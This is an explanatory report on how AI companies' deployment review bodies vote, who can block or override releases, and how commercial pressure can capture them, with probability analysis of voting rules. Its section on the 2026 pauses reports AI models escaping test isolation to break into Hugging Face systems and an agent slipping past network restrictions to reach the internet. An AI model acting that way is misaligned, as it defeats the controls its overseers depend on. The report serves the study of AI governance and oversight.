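# Voting rules, vetoes and membership in internal AI deployment review bodies

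## What does a deployment review body decide, and how can commercial pressure reach it?

A deployment review body is a group inside or attached to an AI company that examines the safety evidence on a new model before the company deploys it. External deployment, or release, makes a model available to customers or the public. Internal deployment lets the company's own staff or systems use a model that the company has not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Some review bodies consist of executives, while others include outside members, whom the company does not employ and whose seats do not depend on its executives. The bodies' powers range from giving an opinion to stopping a release. In nearly every case, the company that wants the release also pays or employs the people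 who judge it, which causes most of the difficulty in designing such a body.

### What the body reviews, and when

Members look at test results, safeguards and the deployment plan. The test results show what the model can do, above all whether it could help someone cause grave harm. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests in three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research) and put the results into a Capabilities Report. Each area has thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it gives a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to elicit them.

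A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users do, and checking who they are. These details come from the April 2025 version of the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

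The deployment plan sets out who gets access to the model, how, and under what supervision. A model can be acceptable as a monitored online service but unacceptable as a free download, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. OpenAI's framework therefore treats a large change in conditions, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as a new deployment with its own review.

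Some companies combine all this in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, and that relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

Review can take place before internal deployment, before release, or at both points. A body that reviews a model only just before release misses a stage at which things can already go wrong. The law mostly covers release, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), yet companies use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer protections. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that companies have many times not put internal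 safeguards in place. Internal use also reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group of staff a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, and OpenAI paused access.

### Four answers and two errors

The body can approve a deployment, approve it with conditions, ask for more evidence, or reject it. A good approval includes written reasons. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that judgement.

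There are recent examples of the other three. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, and required stronger safeguards before release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had many other times asked for information or more data (quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain, 2026). A flat no is rarer, but OpenAI dropped one planned release in September 2026, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Companies can also give a "not yet" to a whole class of models. Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release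 of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

A body can make two kinds of error. An unsafe approval lets through a deployment that the body should have stopped, and a needless refusal stops or delays one that was safe enough. No review brings risk down to zero, so members compare the remaining risk with some standard of what is acceptable, and they can err in either direction.

An unsafe approval and a needless refusal harm different people. The victims of an unsafe approval are mostly outsiders, and there may be many of them. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The company also suffers, through lawsuits and lost reputation. A needless refusal loses the company sales and lets competitors get ahead. It also deprives would-be users of the model's benefits, such as a security team that would have used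 it to repair software. Lost sales appear in the next quarter's accounts, whereas the harm from an unsafe approval may come late, or never, and may be hard to trace to one decision.

A simple calculation shows how this split produces pressure. Let p be the probability that a deployment is unsafe, U the loss from an unsafe approval and R the loss from a needless refusal. Approving has an expected loss of p × U and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × R, so approval is better when p is below R / (U + R). If U is nine times R, the body should approve only when the chance that the deployment is unsafe is under 10%. But if the company would bear only a third of the loss from an unsafe approval and all of the loss from a needless refusal, then U is only three times R for the company, and its limit rises to 25%. If the true chance is 20%, releasing is better for the company but worse for society,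 even though nobody has lied or misread a test.

Commercial capture occurs when a body's decisions follow the company's commercial interest instead of the safety evidence. As the example shows, this does not require bad faith. Members may also have personal reasons to lean toward refusal. The public can blame those who voted for a deployment if harm follows, but hardly anyone can prove that a refusal was unnecessary, because the model was never deployed.

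### Advising, deciding, blocking and overriding

Descriptions of review bodies often confuse four powers: advising, deciding, blocking and overriding. A body that advises gives an opinion that others can ignore. A body that decides gives an answer that takes effect without anyone else's consent. A person or team with a veto can block a deployment whatever the others want, but cannot push one through. A higher authority, such as the chief executive or the board of directors, can override the body by reversing its answer. Some overrides work in both directions, while a one-way override can only turn a yes into a no.

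A company can give these powers to different people. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. The company's leaders can also decide without the group, so the group cannot stop a release by withholding its opinion. A statement that the group reviewed a model therefore does not mean that the group agreed to its release.

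Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, set out the options for a company that wants such a body. The paper dates from April 2023, and its subject is wider than deployment review. It treats an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and overseeing releases is one of six tasks that such a board might have. It identifies five design choices:

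- what responsibilities the board has
- what its legal structure is, in particular whether it belongs to the company or is a separate entity
- who sits on it
- how it makes decisions, and whether those decisions bind the company
- what resources it needs, including money, information and outside expertise.

Schuett and colleagues expect virtually all boards to give each member one vote. A board can require more than half of the votes, a larger share such as 67%, or unanimity. It can count all its members or only those present, and it can set a quorum, the minimum number who must take part. Members with a conflict of interest must abstain. They warn that a very high majority or quorum requirement could leave a board unable to adopt some decisions and so bias it towards inaction. A deadlocked board blocks a release if the company needs its approval, but allows the release if the company may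 go ahead unless the board objects.

The authors think binding decisions reduce risk more than advice does, but they expect many companies to resist them. A separate board can sign a contract with the company that makes its decisions legally binding. The board still cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. Legally binding decisions are very difficult, if not impossible, to secure for a board inside the company, so it has to rely on publishing its view or on its members resigning. According to the authors, the only ethics board with binding powers in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not AI models.

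The paper is more useful as a list of choices than as evidence about which ones work. It draws on a handful of boards, including a council that Google shut down a week after announcing it, and does not estimate how often any voting rule would lead to either error.

### Seven members and one model

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and it wants to start selling access on the first of next month. Seven employees form the review body: two from the safety team, two from research, and one each from security, product and legal. All receive the same test results, safeguards report and deployment plan. The model scored just below the company's danger threshold, but two of the testers believe that a skilled user could push it over.

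Each member votes yes or no on the plan as it stands, so a member who wants conditions or more evidence votes no. A simple majority requires four yes votes, a supermajority might require five, and unanimity requires seven. If the safety team has a veto, its no vote blocks the plan even if every other member votes yes.

### Where commercial pressure can enter

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused their managers in November 2026 of putting the race to win ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Such a complaint does not show where in the process commercial pressure acted, and pressure can act in at least six places.

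Commercial pressure can affect the process before the seven members meet, because somebody has to decide whether a model needs review. A product manager may avoid a review by calling a new model a minor update. OpenAI's 2025 framework guards against this by letting the Safety Advisory Group settle unclear cases. Axon, which makes tasers and police equipment, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its 11-member ethics board, so no voting rule could have helped the board. Nine of the 11 members resigned, as Schuett and colleagues recount.

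Members also depend on whoever prepares the evidence. The team that built the model might write the summary, open with forty passed tests and leave two testers' doubts to page 90. Schuett and colleagues list several such methods, including delivering information late and burying important facts in long documents, and note that a company may slant information unintentionally. It also matters who receives the evidence. At Amazon, a team that finds a dangerous capability reports it to the senior vice president for the team developing the model, the security chief and legal counsel, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Reorganisations can weaken the supply of evidence too, though outsiders may struggle to tell when this has happened. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains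 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Commercial pressure can also reach the body through the power to appoint and dismiss its members. If one of the two researchers votes no in March and the chief executive gives the seat to someone else in April, the other six will remember this at the next vote. Schuett and colleagues would let a board choose its own future members, and would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for the substance of a decision. Members who are employees also risk losing their jobs. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, the three wrote to its oversight bodies that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives only their side of a contested affair, but a member could become more careful without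 knowing who was right.

Executives can also change the decision rule. For example, if a model gets only four of the five yes votes it needs, management can announce that four are enough from now on. A less visible change is to count only the members present. If two of the seven members are travelling, three yes votes are a majority of the remaining five, so fewer than half of all members can release the model.

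A deadline can also put pressure on the body without changing its rules. If the reports arrive on Friday evening and the launch event is on Monday, asking for more evidence, ordinarily the mildest alternative to approval, means cancelling the event. Robinson, a safety employee who left OpenAI in 2026, argued that a fast-paced culture raises the risk of failures (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). Robinson also described the company as releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). Under such a policy, some of the evidence that should inform a release decision arrives only after it is made.

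The last way commercial pressure can reach the decision is through an override, as when five of the seven members vote no and the chief executive releases the model anyway. For boards with binding powers, Schuett and colleagues suggest that the company's directors could reverse a decision only with the same voting majority that the board had reached. A one-way override is stricter, because no executive or director can use it to release a model that the body has refused. However, if the body refuses a model needlessly, the company has no appeal and can only bring better evidence and ask the same seven people again.

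## Who decides on releases at AI companies today?

At most large AI companies, one executive or a small group of them makes the final decision on a release after safety staff give their opinion. The companies describe these arrangements in published safety policies: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is accountability, which means internal and external oversight of whether a company carries out its own policy. None of the six companies is known to have published a voting rule for the people who do this oversight.

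OpenAI was still using the documents in its row in the autumn of 2026. The other five rows describe versions from 2025. Anthropic has since changed its version, and the other companies may have changed theirs.

| Company and document | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Who can override | Voting rule published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and agreements with two attorneys general (October 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board | Board of directors | No; the advisory group's chair settles its position |
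| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025 version, since rewritten) | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Either of the two, if both must agree | Not stated | No |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version) | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body, such as a safety council | The same body | Not stated | No |
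| Microsoft: Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The same officers | Not stated | No |
| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | The same team | Not stated | No |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |

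At Google DeepMind, a model that had reached one of the company's danger thresholds could not go on general release until a standing council found its safety case adequate, so on paper the council could stop a launch. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

At Microsoft, staff had to argue in their recommendation that the model's remaining risk was low or medium, that its benefits outweighed that risk, and that the company could deploy it securely. Executives therefore weighed benefits and risks in the same decision. Meta's leadership team could ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI assigned particular risks to designated staff but did not say who made the final release decision.

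Several of these deciders are groups, and without a voting rule an outsider cannot tell how they would resolve a disagreement. If one of five executives objects to a launch, the objection might stop it, the most senior person might decide, or the other four might go ahead. A statement that "a leadership team" approved the model is consistent with any of these rules.

### Anthropic's two signatures

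Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) jointly made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

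Requiring two people to agree is a unanimity rule, which gives each of them a veto, at least on paper. The 2025 policy contained no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The arrangement protects against a mistake by one person, but both were employees, and one reported to the other.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it is uncertain whether the joint decision survived in the same form. The rewrite withdrew the company's commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that a developer who pauses alone may leave the field to less careful competitors. Withdrawing the commitment gives the people who decide more discretion. An officer who wants to stop can no longer point to a written promise and has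 to persuade the chief executive that stopping is worthwhile.

### OpenAI's chain, step by step

OpenAI has published more of its procedure than the other companies, but it is spread across several documents. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains the internal steps. In a separate document for regulators, issued in May 2026, OpenAI called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In September it rated its Astra model under the framework, which it had already begun to rewrite.

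Staff first send a report on what the model can do to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for deeper investigation, such as tests by outside specialists. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also examines the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose better ones. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

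The group has no published voting rule. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and also appoints the chair, who "makes any final decisions needed" for the group. On a plain reading, a majority of members has no power of its own. If five of the seven reviewers in the earlier example opposed the launch, the chair could still send leadership a favourable recommendation. The framework requires the company to document the group's decision and reasoning, and no public account describes a chair overriding a majority in this way.

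The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the decision. Leadership therefore selects the reviewers and their chair, and decides what to do with their advice. The group also makes recommendations on changes to the framework, and leadership decides on those too.

If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make this exception harder to abuse, but the people who judge whether OpenAI has met them also want to compete.

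Although the advisory group has no veto, any employee may ask for a summary of its recommendation and of the test results, with limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who rejects the group's advice therefore has to expect that colleagues may find out, which makes the advice harder to ignore.

### The foundation's power to halt a release

The last step in the chain lies outside management. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control of it and alone can appoint its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by critics of the restructuring, has compared those concessions with OpenAI's later conduct.

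Several of the concessions concern deployment. The corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board oversees how the corporation develops and deploys models, and it can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, although most of the foundation's other directors do.

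This power is stronger than the one in the 2025 framework. There, the committee can look into decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision", presumably in either direction. Under the agreements, the committee itself can stop a model, which in effect gives it a veto over releases that the chief executive has approved. The published terms give it no power to order a release. OpenAI has not revised the framework to reflect this, so its main safety document still describes the company's old structure.

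The committee has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract, the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or an explanation of how broadly it interprets "safety and security". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many members must agree to halt a release, whether the chair can act alone in an emergency, or what happens if the committee has not finished its review by the launch date. They also cannot tell whether a divided committee would block a launch, because that depends on whether the corporation needs the committee's approval or can proceed unless the committee objects.

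### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York all have rules on how AI companies govern themselves, but none of them prescribes a decision rule.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks them to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is done properly. A board committee or another suitable independent body can carry out the oversight. Companies must also set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and must not proceed with a model that fails to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

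The code lets companies choose how to fill these roles. OpenAI assigned the oversight role for EU purposes to the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not explain how that board could stop a release that the chief executive had approved in San Francisco, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

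California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures the developer follows it, and how the developer reviews risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Each developer decides who reviews the assessments and whether those reviewers can block deployment or internal use. The law also requires developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers.

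As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law. It was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature first passed would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this prohibition. It would have set a standard for deployment decisions, though not a rule about who votes on them.

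SB 53 indirectly affects decision rules, because a company that breaks its own published framework can face penalties. If a framework required five of seven reviewers to approve every release, a company that released a model with only four approvals could be penalized. However, the same penalties discourage companies from publishing such specific rules. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI responded this way by publishing a document for regulators that is narrower than its Preparedness Framework. The newer document omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. It also says that the company "may solicit" outside input, whereas the Preparedness Framework describes working with third parties under certain conditions.

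The criticism has merit, but the difference is smaller for decision-making than for testing. The regulatory document refers to the part of the Preparedness Framework that sets out the roles of the advisory group, the chief executive and the board, so a regulator could argue that OpenAI has adopted those roles as part of its legal commitments. A court would have to decide whether a cross-reference is enough. Even if it is, a regulator could only hold OpenAI to the roles as written, under which the chief executive decides.

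### A joint board that models could bypass

Before these laws existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint review body, the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI said in 2023 that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability. Such a board could in principle resist pressure better than an internal one, because one company's executives cannot dismiss members appointed by the other. But the two companies shared a commercial interest in launching the same products, so neither was a disinterested check on the other. Neither company is known to have published the board's membership or decision rule.

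The board came up in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit over OpenAI's turn away from its non-profit origins, which went to trial in spring 2026. Some testimony concerned a test of GPT-4 in India conducted before the board had reviewed the model. Kevin Roose had reported the allegation in the *New York Times* in June 2024, based on a former OpenAI employee's account, and Microsoft initially disputed it.

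In 2025, Keach Hagey described a claimed exemption from the board's review in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Hagey, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, that the legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, the lawyer denied having said so. Murati later gave her own account of such an exemption. The events are contested, and these accounts are not a finding that Altman or OpenAI broke a rule.

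If the accounts are right, the board's voting rule made no difference in either case, because the board did not vote before the disputed step. In India, the deployment happened before the review. With GPT-4 Turbo, the dispute was over whether the model needed a review at all, and a person who wanted to ship it claimed that it did not. The Safety Advisory Group's power to settle unclear cases only partly solves this problem, because someone has to bring the case to the group, and Murati discovered the discrepancy by asking a colleague.

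### Two formal delays

In the same trial, Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested a delay twice. This testimony is the best public evidence that an oversight body at OpenAI has used its power. Kolter also said that the committee had met no pushback.

The two delays are hard to interpret because OpenAI has not said how many models the committee reviewed, which ones it delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. A low count is equally consistent with a timid committee and with managers who submit models only when they are ready. The committee's requests for information also caused delays, which suggests that formal votes understate its influence. The absence of pushback is somewhat encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if one of the delays had made the company miss a major launch. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that happened.

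The committee's resources are a weakness. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to support their oversight. The agreements require the corporation to supply the people and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, but without staff of their own, members depend on the corporation to explain its models to them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". That may be a fair description of who does the daily work, but it leaves out the committee's power to halt a release.

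### The disputed change to the Preparedness team

Every body in OpenAI's chain relies on the staff who assess dangerous capabilities, so the dispute over the Preparedness team in the summer of 2026 matters for release decisions. The *Financial Times* reported that the team's work on biological and cyber risks went to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team but does not dispute that the work is divided by subject. It told Constantin that separate research leaders handle cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and that all of them report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

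Constantin's original article said the change left no single team with the whole picture, while OpenAI's answer implies that the head of safety has it, and both could be true. A specialist in each area may well produce better tests than a general team. But some dangers span several areas, such as a model that is only moderately good at hacking but can work unsupervised for days, and somebody has to put those findings together before the advisory group meets. If only one manager can do that, the group depends more on that manager's judgement and willingness to report bad news. Nobody has shown that the change altered any release decision.

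### Who ordered the pauses of 2026?

Harm can arise before any release review. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their isolation and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. In the following months, OpenAI twice announced that it had paused work on its most advanced models. These decisions were about training and testing, but who made them is relevant here because they are the most expensive safety decisions the company is known to have made.

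The August pause had more than one cause. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did a significant number of other jobs that did not yet meet new security requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to a pause at the Critical level.

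The announcement uses "we" throughout and names no person or body that ordered the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters, but this does not show that he made the decision. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate had the authority to decide, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, so management most likely ordered the pause itself. OpenAI has said that the foundation's committee would oversee the investigation of the July incident, but not whether the committee asked for the pause, approved it or was only told about it.

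A written commitment probably helped, though OpenAI did less than its wording called for. The framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some work and let other work on Astra continue under tighter controls. By the end of August it had restarted its largest training run, and on 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, still without an updated framework. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising standards it had promised to write beforehand. OpenAI could reply that the August rating was preliminary and that it had introduced substantial safeguards in the meantime. But OpenAI was still reviewing itself, since it wrote the standard, judged whether it had met it and decided when to restart.

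The September pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, found a gap in the network restrictions during a training run and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report, in which the company says it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided to pause" all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Again, the quoted passages do not identify who made the decision. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites in other incidents. The company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and predicted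 that it would have to pause again. Work restarted on 1 October.

In August, Anthropic told reporters that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

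These pauses show that managers will sometimes give up a lot for safety, at least after a public embarrassment and with politicians watching. They are weak evidence about review bodies, because no account describes a body imposing a pause on managers who wanted to continue. If OpenAI's leaders had wanted to keep training in August, it is not publicly known who could have stopped them or whether anyone would have tried. The foundation's committee can halt a release, but its published powers are less clear on whether it can halt training.

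OpenAI has since begun to review models earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, and described full safety cases as something the company was still working towards. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

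OpenAI's most precise published stopping rule applies to individual training and testing jobs. If automated monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. By contrast, under the 2025 framework, the chief executive may decide on a release even if the Safety Advisory Group has not reached a view.

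## How do majority and unanimity rules trade unsafe approvals against needless refusals?

AI companies do not publish how their review bodies vote, so nobody can compare voting rules by their results. Probability theory can partly substitute for this evidence. If we know how often each member judges a model correctly, we can calculate the share of unsafe models that a rule approves and the share of safe models that it rejects.

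Take the seven-member body again. From here on, let p stand for the chance that a member votes correctly, and suppose it is 80% for every member, whether the model is safe or unsafe. A member then votes yes on a safe model with probability 0.8 and on an unsafe one with probability 0.2. Suppose also that members err independently, so that one member's mistake on a model does not make another's more likely. If q is the chance that any one member votes yes, the chance of at least k yes votes among n members is:

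P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Four of the seven members can be chosen in 35 ways, each with probability 0.2⁴ × 0.8³, so the chance of exactly four yes votes on an unsafe model is 2.9%. Adding the chances of five, six and seven yes votes gives 3.3%. The last two columns of the table apply the percentages to 1,000 models, of which 900 are safe.

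| Yes votes required | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved | Unsafe approvals per 1,000 models | Needless refusals per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 96.7% | 3.3 | 30 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 85.2% | 0.5 | 133 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 57.7% | 0.04 | 381 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 21.0% | 0.001 | 711 |

Each additional vote required cuts unsafe approvals at least sevenfold, but it also adds more refusals of safe models than the one before. *Committees hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) describes the same trade-off in organisations that choose projects, where requiring a larger consensus reduces bad approvals but also rejects more good projects. Unanimity blocks most safe models here because all seven members must be right about a safe model, and if each is right 80% of the time, the chance of that is only 21% (0.8⁷). If each were right 95% of the time, unanimity would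 pass 70% of safe models.

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 explains why the simple majority performs well. It applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, each voter must have the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters must be right or wrong independently of each other. The chance that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the group grows (for odd numbers of voters). If each member has an 80% chance of being right, the majority's chance is 89.6% with three members, 94.2% with five and 96.7% with seven.

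The theorem does not justify large bodies under every voting rule. Under unanimity, three members would pass 51% of safe models, and seven would pass 21%. The theorem also does not help a group whose members are usually wrong. If p is below one half, the chance of a correct majority falls towards zero as the group grows (List 2002, *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*).

### When some members always vote yes

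Commercial capture changes these figures a great deal. Suppose that c of the n members vote yes whatever the evidence. Under a rule requiring k yes votes, the company then needs only k − c votes from the other n − c members. If four of seven members are captured, a five-vote rule requires only one yes vote from the other three. An unsafe model is then rejected only if all three vote no, which happens with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, so 48.8% of unsafe models are approved.

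| Yes votes required | No captured members: unsafe / safe approved | Two captured members: unsafe / safe approved | Four captured members: unsafe / safe approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% / 96.7% | 26.3% / 99.3% | 100% / 100% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% / 85.2% | 5.8% / 94.2% | 48.8% / 99.2% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% / 57.7% | 0.7% / 73.7% | 10.4% / 89.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% / 21.0% | 0.03% / 32.8% | 0.8% / 51.2% |

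Under a simple majority rule, two captured members are enough to multiply unsafe approvals by eight. The body would also refuse fewer safe models, so managers might well notice only that it had become easier to work with.

Members who always vote no increase needless refusals. If two of seven members do so, the four votes needed for a majority must come from the other five, and 74% of safe models pass instead of 97%. Under unanimity, one such member blocks every model.

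The voting rule also affects how much it costs to bribe committee members. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) models a firm that offers bribes to get its project approved. Every member knows exactly what the project is worth, so one honest member would be enough to judge it. The best committee in the model still has several members and decides unanimously, because the firm then has to win over all of them, including the least corruptible. The more the firm stands to gain, the larger the committee should be.

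When a rule requires less than unanimity, an outsider can buy approval without paying anything. Name-Correa and Yildirim cite a result by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó about public votes under such rules. The outsider promises each member a reward for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive. If everyone accepts, there are more yes votes than necessary, so no single vote is decisive and the outsider pays nothing.

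This argument for unanimity applies only partly to deployment review. In the bribery model, nobody honestly misjudges a good project, so unanimity causes no needless refusals, whereas in the seven-member example it blocks almost four in five safe models. The firm in the bribery model also pays members one by one. An employer can influence all seven at once, for example with a bonus that depends on the launch date, so adding more employees to the body may barely raise the price of buying its approval.

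### How many votes should a release need?

The right number depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Stated as odds, the earlier condition for approval is that the model's odds of being safe exceed U / R, the loss from an unsafe approval divided by the loss from a needless refusal. A model with a 90% chance of being safe has odds of nine to one.

Every vote changes those odds. A member who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to vote yes on a safe model as on an unsafe one, so each yes vote multiplies the odds of safety by four, and each no vote divides them by four. In general the factor is p / (1 − p). After k yes votes and n − k no votes, the odds are the prior odds (those before the vote) multiplied by that factor to the power 2k − n. Setting this above the cost ratio and taking logarithms gives the required number of votes:

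k > n/2 + [ln(cost ratio) − ln(prior odds of safety)] / [2 ln(p / (1 − p))]

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) proves a more general result, which reduces to this formula when all members are equally skilled. Both assume that members vote honestly under every rule, which game theorists dispute.

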